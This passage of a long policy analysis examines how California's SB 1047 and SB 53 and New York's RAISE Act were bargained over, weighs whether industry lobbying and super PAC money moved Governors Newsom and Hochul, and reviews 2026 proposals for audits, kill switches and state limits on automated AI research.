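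The idea that Wiener misjudged what Newsom would accept fits SB 1047 only roughly, because it isn't clear that Newsom had a fixed limit. Newsom had said his decision might depend on who last spoke to him, which suggests that he hadn't made up his mind when the legislature voted. Wiener may have known that Newsom might veto the bill and decided that the chance of a strong law was worth the risk.

New York's governor was also hard to predict. Shortly after the June vote, Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's o3-pro model about the RAISE Act's chances, as he recounted in *RTFB the RAISE Act*. It gave a 65% chance that the bill would become law as written and only a 15% chance that Hochul would sign it with negotiated amendments, as she later did.

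### What SB 53 did to the cost of refusing

In June 2025, a veto of the RAISE Act would have left the companies it covered subject to no frontier AI law in either state. By December, Newsom had signed SB 53, which would bind most of those companies from January 2026 whatever Hochul did. If SB 53 is a 3 on the scale, the fallback in New York also became a 3.

This made it much easier for the sponsors to refuse a copy of California's law. In the illustration, they get 3 from either a copy or a veto, so they lose nothing by refusing. But it also made a veto easier for Hochul, because the companies would still follow roughly the rules she wanted. If a veto did her no political harm, she would have no reason to sign anything stricter than 3, and the two sides would have nothing to agree on.

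They can reach a deal only if a veto hurts her in some other way. Suppose the embarrassment of a veto would be as bad for her as a law 1 point from her ideal. She will then accept a law at 4, which is 1 point away.

| Illustration | Rules in force after a veto | Strictest law the governor would accept | What the sponsor gains from a law at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SB 53, a veto costs the governor nothing | 0 | Just under 6 | 3 |
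| Before SB 53, a veto costs the governor 1 | 0 | Just under 7 | 3 |
| After SB 53, a veto costs the governor nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| After SB 53, a veto costs the governor 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

SB 53 therefore gave the sponsors a better reason to reject a weak offer but lowered the most they could hope to get. Before SB 53 passed, Hochul might have signed a fairly strict law rather than have none. Afterward, the sponsors were bargaining over how far New York would go beyond California.

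The actual deal looks most like the last row. Hochul's redline was nearly a copy of SB 53, so it belongs at about 3. The final law went somewhat further but remained much closer to the redline than to the June bill. No one can say exactly where the law falls between 3 and 4, or whether those numbers are right.

If Hochul had the last word, she could have offered a law only slightly stricter than California's, and the sponsors should have accepted it as better than nothing. She gave them more than that, so either the legislative leaders' resistance kept her from having the last word, or she was willing to accept something like the final law from the beginning.

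One of Lapowsky's sources argued that there was little difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill. The third column of numbers covers this case, in which a copy gains the sponsors nothing and they lose nothing by refusing it. But the source preferred the legislature's version and had a reason to make this argument to a reporter whether or not it was true, because Hochul was more likely to improve her offer if she believed the sponsors would otherwise refuse it.

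The remark was mostly right about the duties on large companies. But even a copy of California's law would have let New York enforce those duties and given some protection if California repealed its own law. If the sponsors valued those benefits at half a point, they risked losing half a point by refusing. That is a small loss to risk for the chance of a better offer, but they would probably have regretted refusing if Hochul had gone through with the veto.

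It is harder to judge how much vetoing the RAISE Act would have hurt Hochul politically. According to Mowshowitz, 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill, but he admitted that few of them cared much about it. Her record also suggests that most vetoes did her little harm. In 2025 she vetoed two bills to strengthen the state's public records law, one of which had passed unanimously. She also vetoed a bill to create an advocate for utility customers while energy costs were a major public concern. The RAISE Act was different mainly because of the press coverage, the campaign by parents and the timing of Trump's order.

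### How Trump's order changed the alternatives

Trump's order of 11 December 2025 called for legal challenges to state AI laws and, according to its critics, threatened states' broadband funding. It exempted laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI, but did not specifically exempt laws on frontier models. The order could not cancel SB 53 by itself, because only Congress can override state laws, as KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) explained. Its practical effect was therefore unclear in the last week of the New York talks.

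The order made SB 53 a less reliable fallback for the sponsors. If they refused Hochul's offer and the federal government then defeated California's law, the companies would have no state rules to follow. If there was a one-in-three chance that SB 53 would fall while a New York law survived, the fallback would be worth 2 on average instead of 3, and a New York copy of it would be worth one point to the sponsors as insurance.

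But a copy is good insurance only if the two laws are unlikely to be invalidated together. An act of Congress preempting state AI laws would probably have displaced both, and many of the legal arguments against one would have applied to the other. The order probably made refusing somewhat riskier for the sponsors, though less so than it first appears.

Trump's executive order gave Hochul a reason to stay close to California's law, since a stricter one might attract a federal lawsuit or put funding at risk. But it also made a veto harder, because vetoing the bill would have made her look as if she were doing what Trump wanted. Newsom had shown how a Democratic governor could use the order politically. On the day Trump signed it, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* attacked the order and listed California's laws on frontier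 models and catastrophic harms among those under threat. It would have been awkward for Hochul to veto New York's version the following week.

That kind of criticism did not always stop her. In the same round of decisions, she vetoed a bill to preserve a law requiring companies to disclose their true owners, after the Trump administration weakened the federal rules it relied on. John Kaehny of Reinvent Albany told New York Focus that she had "sided with the Trump administration". On AI, however, she moved toward the sponsors after the order. If she had mainly feared a federal lawsuit, she would have had more reason to insist on the redline. Her concessions fit better with wanting to avoid a veto, although they could also have come from pressure by legislative leaders unrelated to Trump.

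The order came too late to affect Newsom's decisions on SB 1047 and SB 53.

### What the model leaves out

Romer and Rosenthal designed their model for a single vote in which everyone knows what everyone else wants. They deliberately ignored repeated bargaining and trades between issues. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Some of what it omits matters a good deal in the bargaining over these bills.

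The illustration omits later bills. In it, a veto leaves the California sponsor with nothing, but Wiener came back the next year, when he could hold Newsom to the veto message and the working group's report. A sponsor who expects a second chance can risk sending a stricter bill the first time. A governor who would rather sign a bill at 5.9 than have no law might still veto it if signing would encourage other sponsors to push just as hard.

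Reputation probably mattered even more to Hochul, because she bargained over so many bills. According to New York Focus, she vetoed or negotiated changes to 228 bills in 2025, more than a quarter of those that passed. If sponsors had learned that she always improved her first offer, every later negotiation would have been harder for her. She therefore had a reason to hold to the redline even if she hardly minded the additions to the RAISE Act. The sponsors had reputations to consider too. Bores was running for Congress, and a signed law, even a weaker one, was likely to be more useful to him than a veto. The model includes only the strictness of the law, so it makes refusing look easier for him than it probably was.

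Hochul and the legislature were also settling other bills that month. In the same week as the RAISE Act deal, she agreed to support a slightly amended bill allowing medical aid in dying (City & State, 2025). There is no evidence that anyone traded one bill for the other. But legislators wanted many other things from the governor, and would soon be negotiating a state budget in which she had the stronger position. It could have been worthwhile for them to accept less on AI in return for a concession elsewhere, which would count as a loss on a scale that measures only AI rules.

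In the illustration, the sponsor is also the only person on the legislature's side. In New York, the leaders of both houses had to agree too, and they had to protect the interests of all their members. They might have accepted the redline to keep good relations with Hochul, which would have weakened Gounardes and Bores's position. Instead, they reportedly refused it, which made the sponsors' own threat to walk away more credible.

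## Whether industry money moved the governors

Critics of both governors blamed industry money. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the groups behind the bill, blamed "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", the Los Angeles Times reported. When Hochul sent her redline, someone who had read it thought a super PAC had scared her. Opponents of the bills spent money in both states, and both governors took donations from people in the industry. But the public record doesn't show that money changed either governor's mind, and in New York some of the money came from the bill's own supporters.

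### Lobbying and donations in California

Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California's legislature, governor's office and state agencies from January through June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. That sum covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. The companies probably spent more than an even share of it on such a prominent bill, but the total doesn't show how much.

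Google reported $10.7 million in lobbying expenses for July through September 2024, the quarter in which the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. CalMatters called this the largest quarterly total in a decade. But nearly $10 million of it went to two associations that, according to LAist, ran advertisements against two other bills, which would have made technology companies help pay for journalism. That left about $1 million for everything else Google lobbied on. Amazon spent more than $918,000 on lobbying in the same quarter and Meta nearly $366,000, again without a separate figure for SB 1047.

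These totals also leave out some of the opposition. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported SB 1047, told Pluribus News that the venture capital industry had activated a network of AI companies against the bill. If a startup founder calls the governor's office at an investor's suggestion, the call may not appear in a lobbying report.

Consumer Watchdog says in *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* that Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator and Anthropic lobbied Newsom's office to kill the bill. Including Anthropic is misleading, because the company had wanted changes to the bill but wrote to Newsom in tentative support after Wiener amended it (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

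No comparable spending figure is available for SB 53. Wiener had left out most of what the large AI companies had fought in SB 1047, so they had less reason to spend money seeking a veto.

Newsom received his largest known donations from the technology industry well before any of these bills. More than half a dozen executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall, the Los Angeles Times reported. They included the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Ron Conway, but also the founders of DoorDash and Netflix, whose businesses SB 1047 would hardly have affected. The donations may have given the donors easier access to Newsom three years later, but they are weak evidence that anyone paid for a veto.

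Newsom's friendships in the industry predate the donations. Google's founders were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding, and Marc Benioff, the Salesforce chief executive who interviewed him on stage at Dreamforce, is godfather to his oldest child. In 2013, Newsom wrote a book about how slowly governments adopt new technology. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, told the newspaper that "his favorite word is 'innovation.'" A politician with these views might well have vetoed SB 1047 without any donations, and people in technology may have donated because he already held them.

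Newsom's record on other technology bills is mixed. Consumer Watchdog notes that TechNet, a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, opposed five bills that he vetoed in 2024, among them SB 1047 and a bill to make web browsers respect users' privacy choices. But in the same year he signed a bill to limit addictive social media feeds for children over the objections of two other technology trade groups. He also signed 17 bills related to AI. Consumer Watchdog lists only the vetoes, not the bills Newsom signed despite TechNet's opposition, so its list doesn't show whether TechNet usually got its way.

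### Members of Congress who opposed SB 1047

Newsom also heard objections to SB 1047 from fellow Democrats in Congress. On 15 August 2024, eight California members of the House of Representatives wrote to him opposing the bill, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*. Zoe Lofgren led the group, and the others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, separately said that the bill could hold back innovation in California.

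The eight wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI's risks were "still in their infancy", so the bill relied on technical standards that did not yet exist. They thought the bill would create unnecessary risks for California's economy with little benefit to public safety. They also objected that developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, could not reasonably control what other people did with them.

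Their letter was dated the same day as Wiener's main concessions, so they were probably writing about the earlier text. Some of the amendments helped open-source developers but didn't satisfy all of them. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, favored AI regulation in general, but its president, Mark Surman, still thought after the veto that the bill would probably have shut out people who build on open models.

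The members of Congress also complained that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as disinformation and deepfakes. Newsom drew the same contrast a month later at Dreamforce. The distinction was common in debates about AI, so he could have picked it up elsewhere, but he had clearly absorbed it. The letter also let him veto the bill without seeming to side only with companies. Lofgren sat beside him at the Democratic National Convention a few days after sending it.

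### Lobbying and donations in New York

The campaign against the RAISE Act targeted the governor more directly, because Hochul had six months to decide. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported in August that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a "lobbying blitz" for a veto. In early December, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act.

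The most specific spending figure is for the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. By early October 2025 it had spent at least $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in New York, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Its spending on the RAISE Act alone was probably lower, since the total covers all AI regulation in the state. In June the group sent legislators a memo warning that the RAISE Act and other AI bills threatened New York's position as "a hub for innovation and entrepreneurship", City & State reported. After the bill passed, the group's website, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, urged visitors to tell Hochul to veto it.

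Hochul was also raising money for her 2026 campaign while the RAISE Act awaited her decision. Dayen reported that Conway, who had helped Newsom fight the recall, held a fundraiser for her, as did Tech:NYC. Conway had opposed the bill for months. LittleSis, a group that tracks ties between donors and politicians, lists AI companies as a relatively new class of major Hochul donors, alongside real estate, finance and gambling. The group suggests that the companies could be trying to curry favor with her.

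The public doesn't know how much Conway or Tech:NYC raised. New York Focus's *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds* (2026) explains that a New York candidate must disclose who hosted a fundraiser only if a donor paid for a specific event expense. Hochul avoided a stricter rule by staying out of the state's matching funds program.

Hochul raised $5.4 million in the second half of 2025 and entered the election year with $20 million, according to City & State (2026). No single donor could give more than $18,000, so she depended on a large number of wealthy people. An industry could still matter to her if its members gave together.

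| Money | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Google lobbying in California, January to June 2024 | Nearly $800,000 | SB 1047 and dozens of other policies |
| Google lobbying in California, July to September 2024 | $10.7 million | Mostly advertisements against journalism bills |
| Technology donors to Newsom, 2021 | Over $100,000 each from more than six people | His campaign against the recall |
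| American Innovators Network, 2025 | At least $300,000 | Opposition to AI regulation in New York |
| Bores's fundraiser for Hochul, 2025 | $250,000 | Her campaign for governor |
| First advertisements against Bores, December 2025 | $118,350 | An attack on his campaign for Congress |

### The attack on Bores in the week of the redline

The best-known claim that money influenced Hochul is based on the last entry in the table. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

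*The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) reports that Leading the Future announced in November, while Hochul was still considering the RAISE Act, that it would target Bores. Think Big, one of its affiliates, then spent $118,350 opposing his campaign, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Think Big's advertisement appeared the same week as Hochul's redline and described his bill as "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

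Because the primary was still more than six months away, Lapowsky thought the group might also have been trying to influence Hochul. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," said one of the people who had reviewed the redline.

Kristin Devoe, Hochul's spokesperson, responded that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judges every bill on its merits. Her comment about donations doesn't address the source's claim, which was that Hochul feared attack ads. Saying that Hochul judges bills on their merits does deny that claim, but any governor's office would say the same.

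The source's theory deserves to be taken seriously. Hochul was up for election within a year, and a group with $100 million had just shown it would target a Democratic legislator over this bill. The redline also addressed the advertisement's main complaint, since a New York law copied from California's would hardly add to a patchwork of state laws.

But the source offered a gut reaction and didn't report anything Hochul or her staff had said. The timing is also weak evidence. The advertisement began before Lapowsky's article appeared, but the reports don't show that it began before Hochul's office wrote the redline. Hochul also had other reasons to copy California's text. Companies had been asking her to move the bill closer to SB 53 since Newsom signed SB 53, and Trump was making the same complaint about a patchwork of state laws that week.

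Hochul's next move also fits the theory poorly. Within ten days of sending the redline, she accepted a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines than California's. Leading the Future was still active, so if fear of it had led her to send the redline, that fear was not enough to make her keep to it. She may still have feared it somewhat but feared a fight with legislative leaders more.

### Money on the other side

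Bores also raised money for Hochul, so he too could have expected favorable treatment if donations bought it. Lapowsky reported that his fundraiser brought her campaign $250,000, more than twice what Think Big spent on its first advertisements against him. At the $18,000 limit, he would have needed at least 14 donors. If she raised all of it in the second half of 2025, it made up almost 5% of her total for those six months.

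He may have received some, since Hochul improved her offer after sending the redline. But this explanation, like the one about the super PAC, links a payment to a later decision without any evidence about what the governor was thinking.

Lapowsky's sources also said that the redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked, which would suggest that Hochul wasn't simply following the industry's instructions. Dayen casts doubt on this, reporting that a Tech:NYC representative had recently told The New York Times that the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's SB 53. The redline made that change. Both accounts could be true if Tech:NYC wanted a bill closer to SB 53 but liked a few of the RAISE Act's provisions. Its general position was still much closer to Hochul's than the sources implied.

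The failure of the bill's most determined opponents to get a veto is more telling. The American Innovators Network and its backers had campaigned since the summer to kill the bill, but Hochul gave them only a weaker law, which she then agreed to strengthen slightly. The companies that wanted New York to follow California got most of what they had asked for, but there was also a practical case for a common text.

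Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the signed law, but this doesn't rule out industry influence on Hochul, because companies that had successfully lobbied for a weaker law would also be pleased with it. Even Leading the Future, which had called the bill uninformed and bureaucratic, later claimed to support the RAISE Act. One of the group's leaders cited the law to CNBC as proof that it was not against state regulation.

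The industry was also divided, so a governor could not have pleased everyone who works in AI. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that employees of AI companies gave Bores's congressional campaign more than $350,000. Anthropic employees gave the most, $186,000, but Google employees gave $73,800 and OpenAI employees $57,500, even though their employers or those companies' leaders had opposed his bill or his campaign.

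### Jobs, elections and ambition

Newsom and Hochul had reasons other than donations to worry about the technology industry's health. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Los Angeles Times that many of Newsom's constituents work in tech, and that a healthy industry was "critical to paying for California's social safety net". O'Boyle was speaking for the industry, but his point is sound. A governor whose budget depends on taxes from successful companies has good reason to listen when they say a bill will drive them away.

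The influence of money is very hard to isolate, because a governor protecting jobs and a governor pleasing donors would both have been wary of SB 1047. Distinguishing the two motives would require a bill that threatened donors but not the state's economy, or the reverse, and frontier AI bills do neither. Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce about keeping California's dominance support the economic explanation, but he would probably not have mentioned donors even if they had influenced him.

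Newsom could not run for a third term as governor, and many people expected him to run for president. He would need wealthy donors, of whom Silicon Valley has many, and Democratic primary voters, who might distrust a candidate who had repeatedly sided with technology companies. SB 53 suited both groups because it let him claim the country's first frontier AI safety law while requiring little of the companies. Presidential ambition is therefore a plausible reason for him to want a compromise. It explains the 2024 veto less well, and there is no direct evidence that he had a presidential campaign in mind when he decided on either bill.

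Hochul was much closer to an election. In January 2026 she faced a Democratic primary challenge from her own lieutenant governor, Antonio Delgado, and a general election in November. Donors mattered for both, but so did voters, and voters were unfriendly to the AI industry. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 57% of American voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, according to Rogelberg. *Hochul runs on halting data centers in new ad* (Krichevsky, 2026) reported that by September she was running an advertisement about her moratorium on new data centers. She evidently thought opposing part of the AI industry would win her votes.

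Few voters were thinking about frontier models, which makes it difficult to explain the RAISE Act this way. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. This strengthens the case for industry influence in one respect, because lobbyists can influence a bill most when voters aren't paying attention. Hochul could remove the ban on dangerous releases in December 2025 without much risk that voters would notice, but an opponent could have explained a veto of the whole bill more easily in an advertisement.

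Hochul's decisions after the November election don't follow a single pattern either. *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (Willard and Campbell, 2026) reports that she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots on 24 November 2026, but she had also vetoed the bill on AI accuracy warnings. If the campaign alone had made her tough on AI companies, she would have had little reason to sign the toy ban three weeks after the election.

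### Bores's defeat and Wiener's victory

The Assembly sponsor and the Senate sponsor who ran for Congress in 2026 had both made AI regulation part of their reputation, so their races looked like a test of whether the industry could punish a politician for it. Bores ran in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, and lost the Democratic primary on 23 June with 35% of the vote to 39.1% for Micah Lasher, another assemblyman.

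By then, groups with ties to the AI industry had spent $27.41 million on Bores, about $19.26 million to support him and $8.15 million to oppose him. These figures come from Federal Election Commission data cited in AInauten News' *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of a report in The Verge. Transformer's tracker had earlier shown $5.5 million for him and $4.17 million against him, so the support grew much faster than the opposition.

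Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that the money against Bores came from Leading the Future, whose donors included Brockman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Much of the money for Bores came from groups connected to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules and had received $20 million from Anthropic in February. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million.

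Leading the Future blamed "Anthropic and its allies" for starting the spending war and put their spending at $21 million, according to Janssen. But in this race, at least, Leading the Future acted first. It announced its plan to target Bores in November 2025, three months before Anthropic's donation. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, made a better version of the argument when he told Rogelberg that investors had created Leading the Future because Anthropic was supporting state AI laws.

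Bores's defeat is weak evidence of whether voters wanted AI regulation, because Lasher wanted it too. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as AInauten News notes, and after winning he promised that neither group of AI companies would tell him how to protect children, jobs or the environment. He also had advantages unrelated to AI. He was a protégé of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and had the party establishment's support and $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Observers had expected him to win.

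The effect of the spending against Bores can't be separated from the effects of these advantages and of the spending for him. The attacks may have lost Bores votes, but they also made him nationally known and attracted more than twice as much money in his defense. Nobody can say how he would have done if both sides had spent nothing.

His race might still affect how other legislators behave. Kovacevich thought that Leading the Future was partly trying to warn politicians that regulating AI without the industry's input would make them a target, and that Public First Action was partly trying to show them that it would support them. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Leading the Future had $31.5 million left at the end of the same month, after giving $20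 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

When Hochul negotiated the RAISE Act in December 2025, she had seen Leading the Future attack a sponsor, but she could not have known that much larger sums would later support him or how his primary would end. The threat probably looked more one-sided to her than it turned out to be, so the outcome of the primary can't show whether the threat worried her.

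Wiener did better, winning Pelosi's San Francisco seat in November against Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). The only AI-linked money that Transformer's tracker lists for the race is indirect, a $3.5 million gift from Public First Action to Abundant Future, which backed Wiener. Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million behind him in October (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*).

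Even if Abundant Future had spent its whole gift on Wiener, it would have supplied only about a third of the money behind him. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, counted at least $18 million in spending for him and $5 million for Chan. They also credited his experience and early start. Pelosi had criticized SB 1047 in 2024, but she endorsed Chan only about two weeks before the June primary (Mission Local, 2026), and there is no sign that AI was the reason. Wiener had been known in San Francisco for years, especially for his work on housing, and many of his voters may never have heard of either AI bill.

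## Why both governors asked for tougher rules in 2026

Newsom and Hochul each signed a disclosure law in 2025 that left out the sponsors' strictest rules. In September 2026, three days apart, both said their states might need more regulation. Newsom ordered his agencies to recommend specific changes to California law, some of which he had vetoed two years earlier. Hochul was vaguer. She introduced an official to help run New York's new AI office and said the state could look into a "kill switch" for AI models.

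### Newsom's order of 18 September

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on four possible changes to state law:

- large frontier developers would have outside evaluators on site in their labs, carrying out periodic audits and tests
- outside evaluators would check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file
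- frontier models would need a "kill switch", and evaluators would keep checking that it worked
- developers would have to report a range of incidents in which they lose control of a model, including the kinds that had come to light that summer

The agency had to consult national experts and say whether each change was feasible and likely to work.

Newsom had a new kind of evaluator in mind. Earlier in September he had signed SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, which sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organizations" to review AI models for safety risks. He had also signed AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Bauer-Kahan's committee had added outside audits to SB 53 in 2025, but negotiators removed them. The two new laws help establish a pool of qualified inspectors, but Newsom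 was still asking whether to require frontier developers to give them access.

*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) notes that some of the order's ideas came from SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. The order covers the history of California's AI policy at length, including the 2025 expert report and SB 53, but does not mention SB 1047.

The order also committed Newsom to very little. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted that it did not yet require a shutoff. By mid-September the legislature had finished passing ordinary bills for the year, and Newsom would leave office in January. He told Politico that week that he might call a special session. Unless he did, his successor would have to sign any bill based on his agencies' recommendations. Newsom made a firmer commitment by signing SB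 813 and AB 1405.

### What the November report recommended

The agency published its 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. None of them had led the working group that Newsom appointed in 2024.

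*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state's summary of the report, begins with the recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that independent evaluators test and verify compliance while a model is being trained, developed and deployed. SB 53, by contrast, requires each developer to write and follow its own safety framework.

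It also recommends wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown authority. Developers would need a verified plan for containing and shutting down a dangerous model, and the state could order them to do both immediately in an emergency.

The most novel recommendation would let the state cap how far companies develop and use recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that works on law and AI, described this as a ban, but the summary describes a power that the state could use if it needed to.

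Bullock's reaction appeared in a collection of endorsements from Newsom's press office, which included only supporters. Some of them mentioned details that the summary leaves out. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, welcomed a recommendation to classify companies that spend heavily on AI research as large frontier developers, whatever their revenue. Bullock observed that the report leaves it to the legislature to decide who chooses the evaluators and who pays them. This gap is important because an evaluator that depends on a developer for business has a reason to be lenient.

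Much of this was in the bills that the two governors had vetoed or rewritten:

| Recommended in November 2026 | SB 1047 as passed | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety standards set by the state | Partly: a duty of reasonable care, with state guidance | Partly: a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk |
| Independent checks on developers | Yes, yearly audits | No, lawmakers had already removed them |
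| Reporting of incidents that have hurt no one | Yes, if they raise the risk of critical harm | Yes, if they raise the risk of critical harm |
| Developers able to shut models down | Yes | No |
| State power to order a shutdown | Only through a court | Only through a court |
| State power to cap automated AI research | No | No |
| Full duties triggered by spending | Yes, above $100 million in computing for one model | Yes, above $100 million in computing |

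On shutdowns, Newsom's own administration was now recommending more than he had vetoed, because the state would no longer need a court order.

The spending test would undo one of the compromises of 2025. Depending on the amount the legislature sets, the rules could again cover startups that have spent heavily on a powerful model but sold little.

The summary does not mention a ban on releasing dangerous models, which both original bills contained. Minimum standards could have the same effect if a model had to meet limits on what it may do before it could be released, but they could also require only better testing and security.

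### What Hochul announced

Hochul held her press conference in Manhattan on 21 September, with Bores, Gounardes and Attorney General Letitia James beside her. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that Hochul introduced Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. He would be deputy director of the office the sponsors had secured in the December 2025 deal, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

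Most of the announcement was about carrying out the law Hochul had already signed. Developers would have to start registering in November (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, 2026), and enforcement would begin in January. The kill switch was the new idea, and she said only that the state could investigate it. She called President Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions" and said that New York had a new "sheriff of AI street" (Clark, *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*, 2026).

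Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this "a significant about-face" for a governor who had watered down the RAISE Act a year before. Her tone had changed, but she didn't offer to restore anything she had removed from the bill. Neither version of the RAISE Act required a kill switch, and Newsom had proposed one three days earlier, so she was following him rather than returning to the sponsors' text. She had also followed California in December 2025, when doing so meant weakening New York's bill.

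On 29 September, Hochul held a meeting on AI's impact on the state (CBS News, *New York's top leaders brainstorm AI policy recommendations*, 2026). In November, she set up a state research center to study whether AI systems are safe and secure (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026).

### RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes did not wait for Hochul to say what she wanted. At the end of October he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill that they called RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on developing them over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). These companies would have four main obligations or limits:

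- Every three months, they would report how much of their AI research they had automated, and whether they were using models to speed up work on future ones.
- They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research.
- Independent examiners, licensed by the state, would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments.
- DIGIT could limit the computing power they use for training and automated research when this was necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

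The attorney general could also ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's release in New York. This would restore part of what the sponsors lost in 2025, but unlike the original ban, it would let a company go ahead until a judge stopped it.

The spending test is meant to cover well-funded companies that have not yet released a product, but its threshold is much higher than the old one. The June 2025 bill would have fully covered a startup that had spent $200 million on computing. Under the new test, that startup would have none of the new duties unless its other development costs brought its total above $1 billion.

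Gounardes wrote his bill separately from California's report, which came out about three weeks later, but the two have a lot in common. Both rely on outside evaluators, and both would let a state agency slow down automated AI research. New York's bill would do this by limiting computing power, which is easier to measure than self-improvement. But this is a cruder approach, because it could also restrict safety research that runs on the same chips.

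Hochul does not appear to have taken a public position on RAISE Act 2.0. On 24 November she said AI regulation would be a key topic in her next State of the State address, the January speech in which New York governors set out their plans for the year (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). She could use the speech to back the bill, propose a narrower one or concentrate on other uses of AI, such as chatbots for children. New York's two-year legislative term ends in December, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill in January in any case.

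### Illinois required audits first

By September another Democratic governor, JB Pritzker of Illinois, had already accepted one of the measures Newsom was asking about. In July 2026 he signed SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The American Enterprise Institute groups the law with California's and New York's because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

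The Illinois law is useful for judging what moved the other two governors, because a state evidently didn't need a crisis to go beyond SB 53. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its session at the end of May, so it had almost certainly approved the audits before the summer's most alarming AI incidents.

But requiring audits was probably easier in Illinois. Newsom had worried in 2024 about losing California's lead in AI, and Illinois had no comparable lead to lose. The Illinois requirement may also have made audits easier for companies to accept in California and New York, because a developer that already has to hire an auditor for Illinois can show the same audit to the other two states if their rules are similar. SB 53 had similarly made New York's bill easier for companies to accept in 2025.

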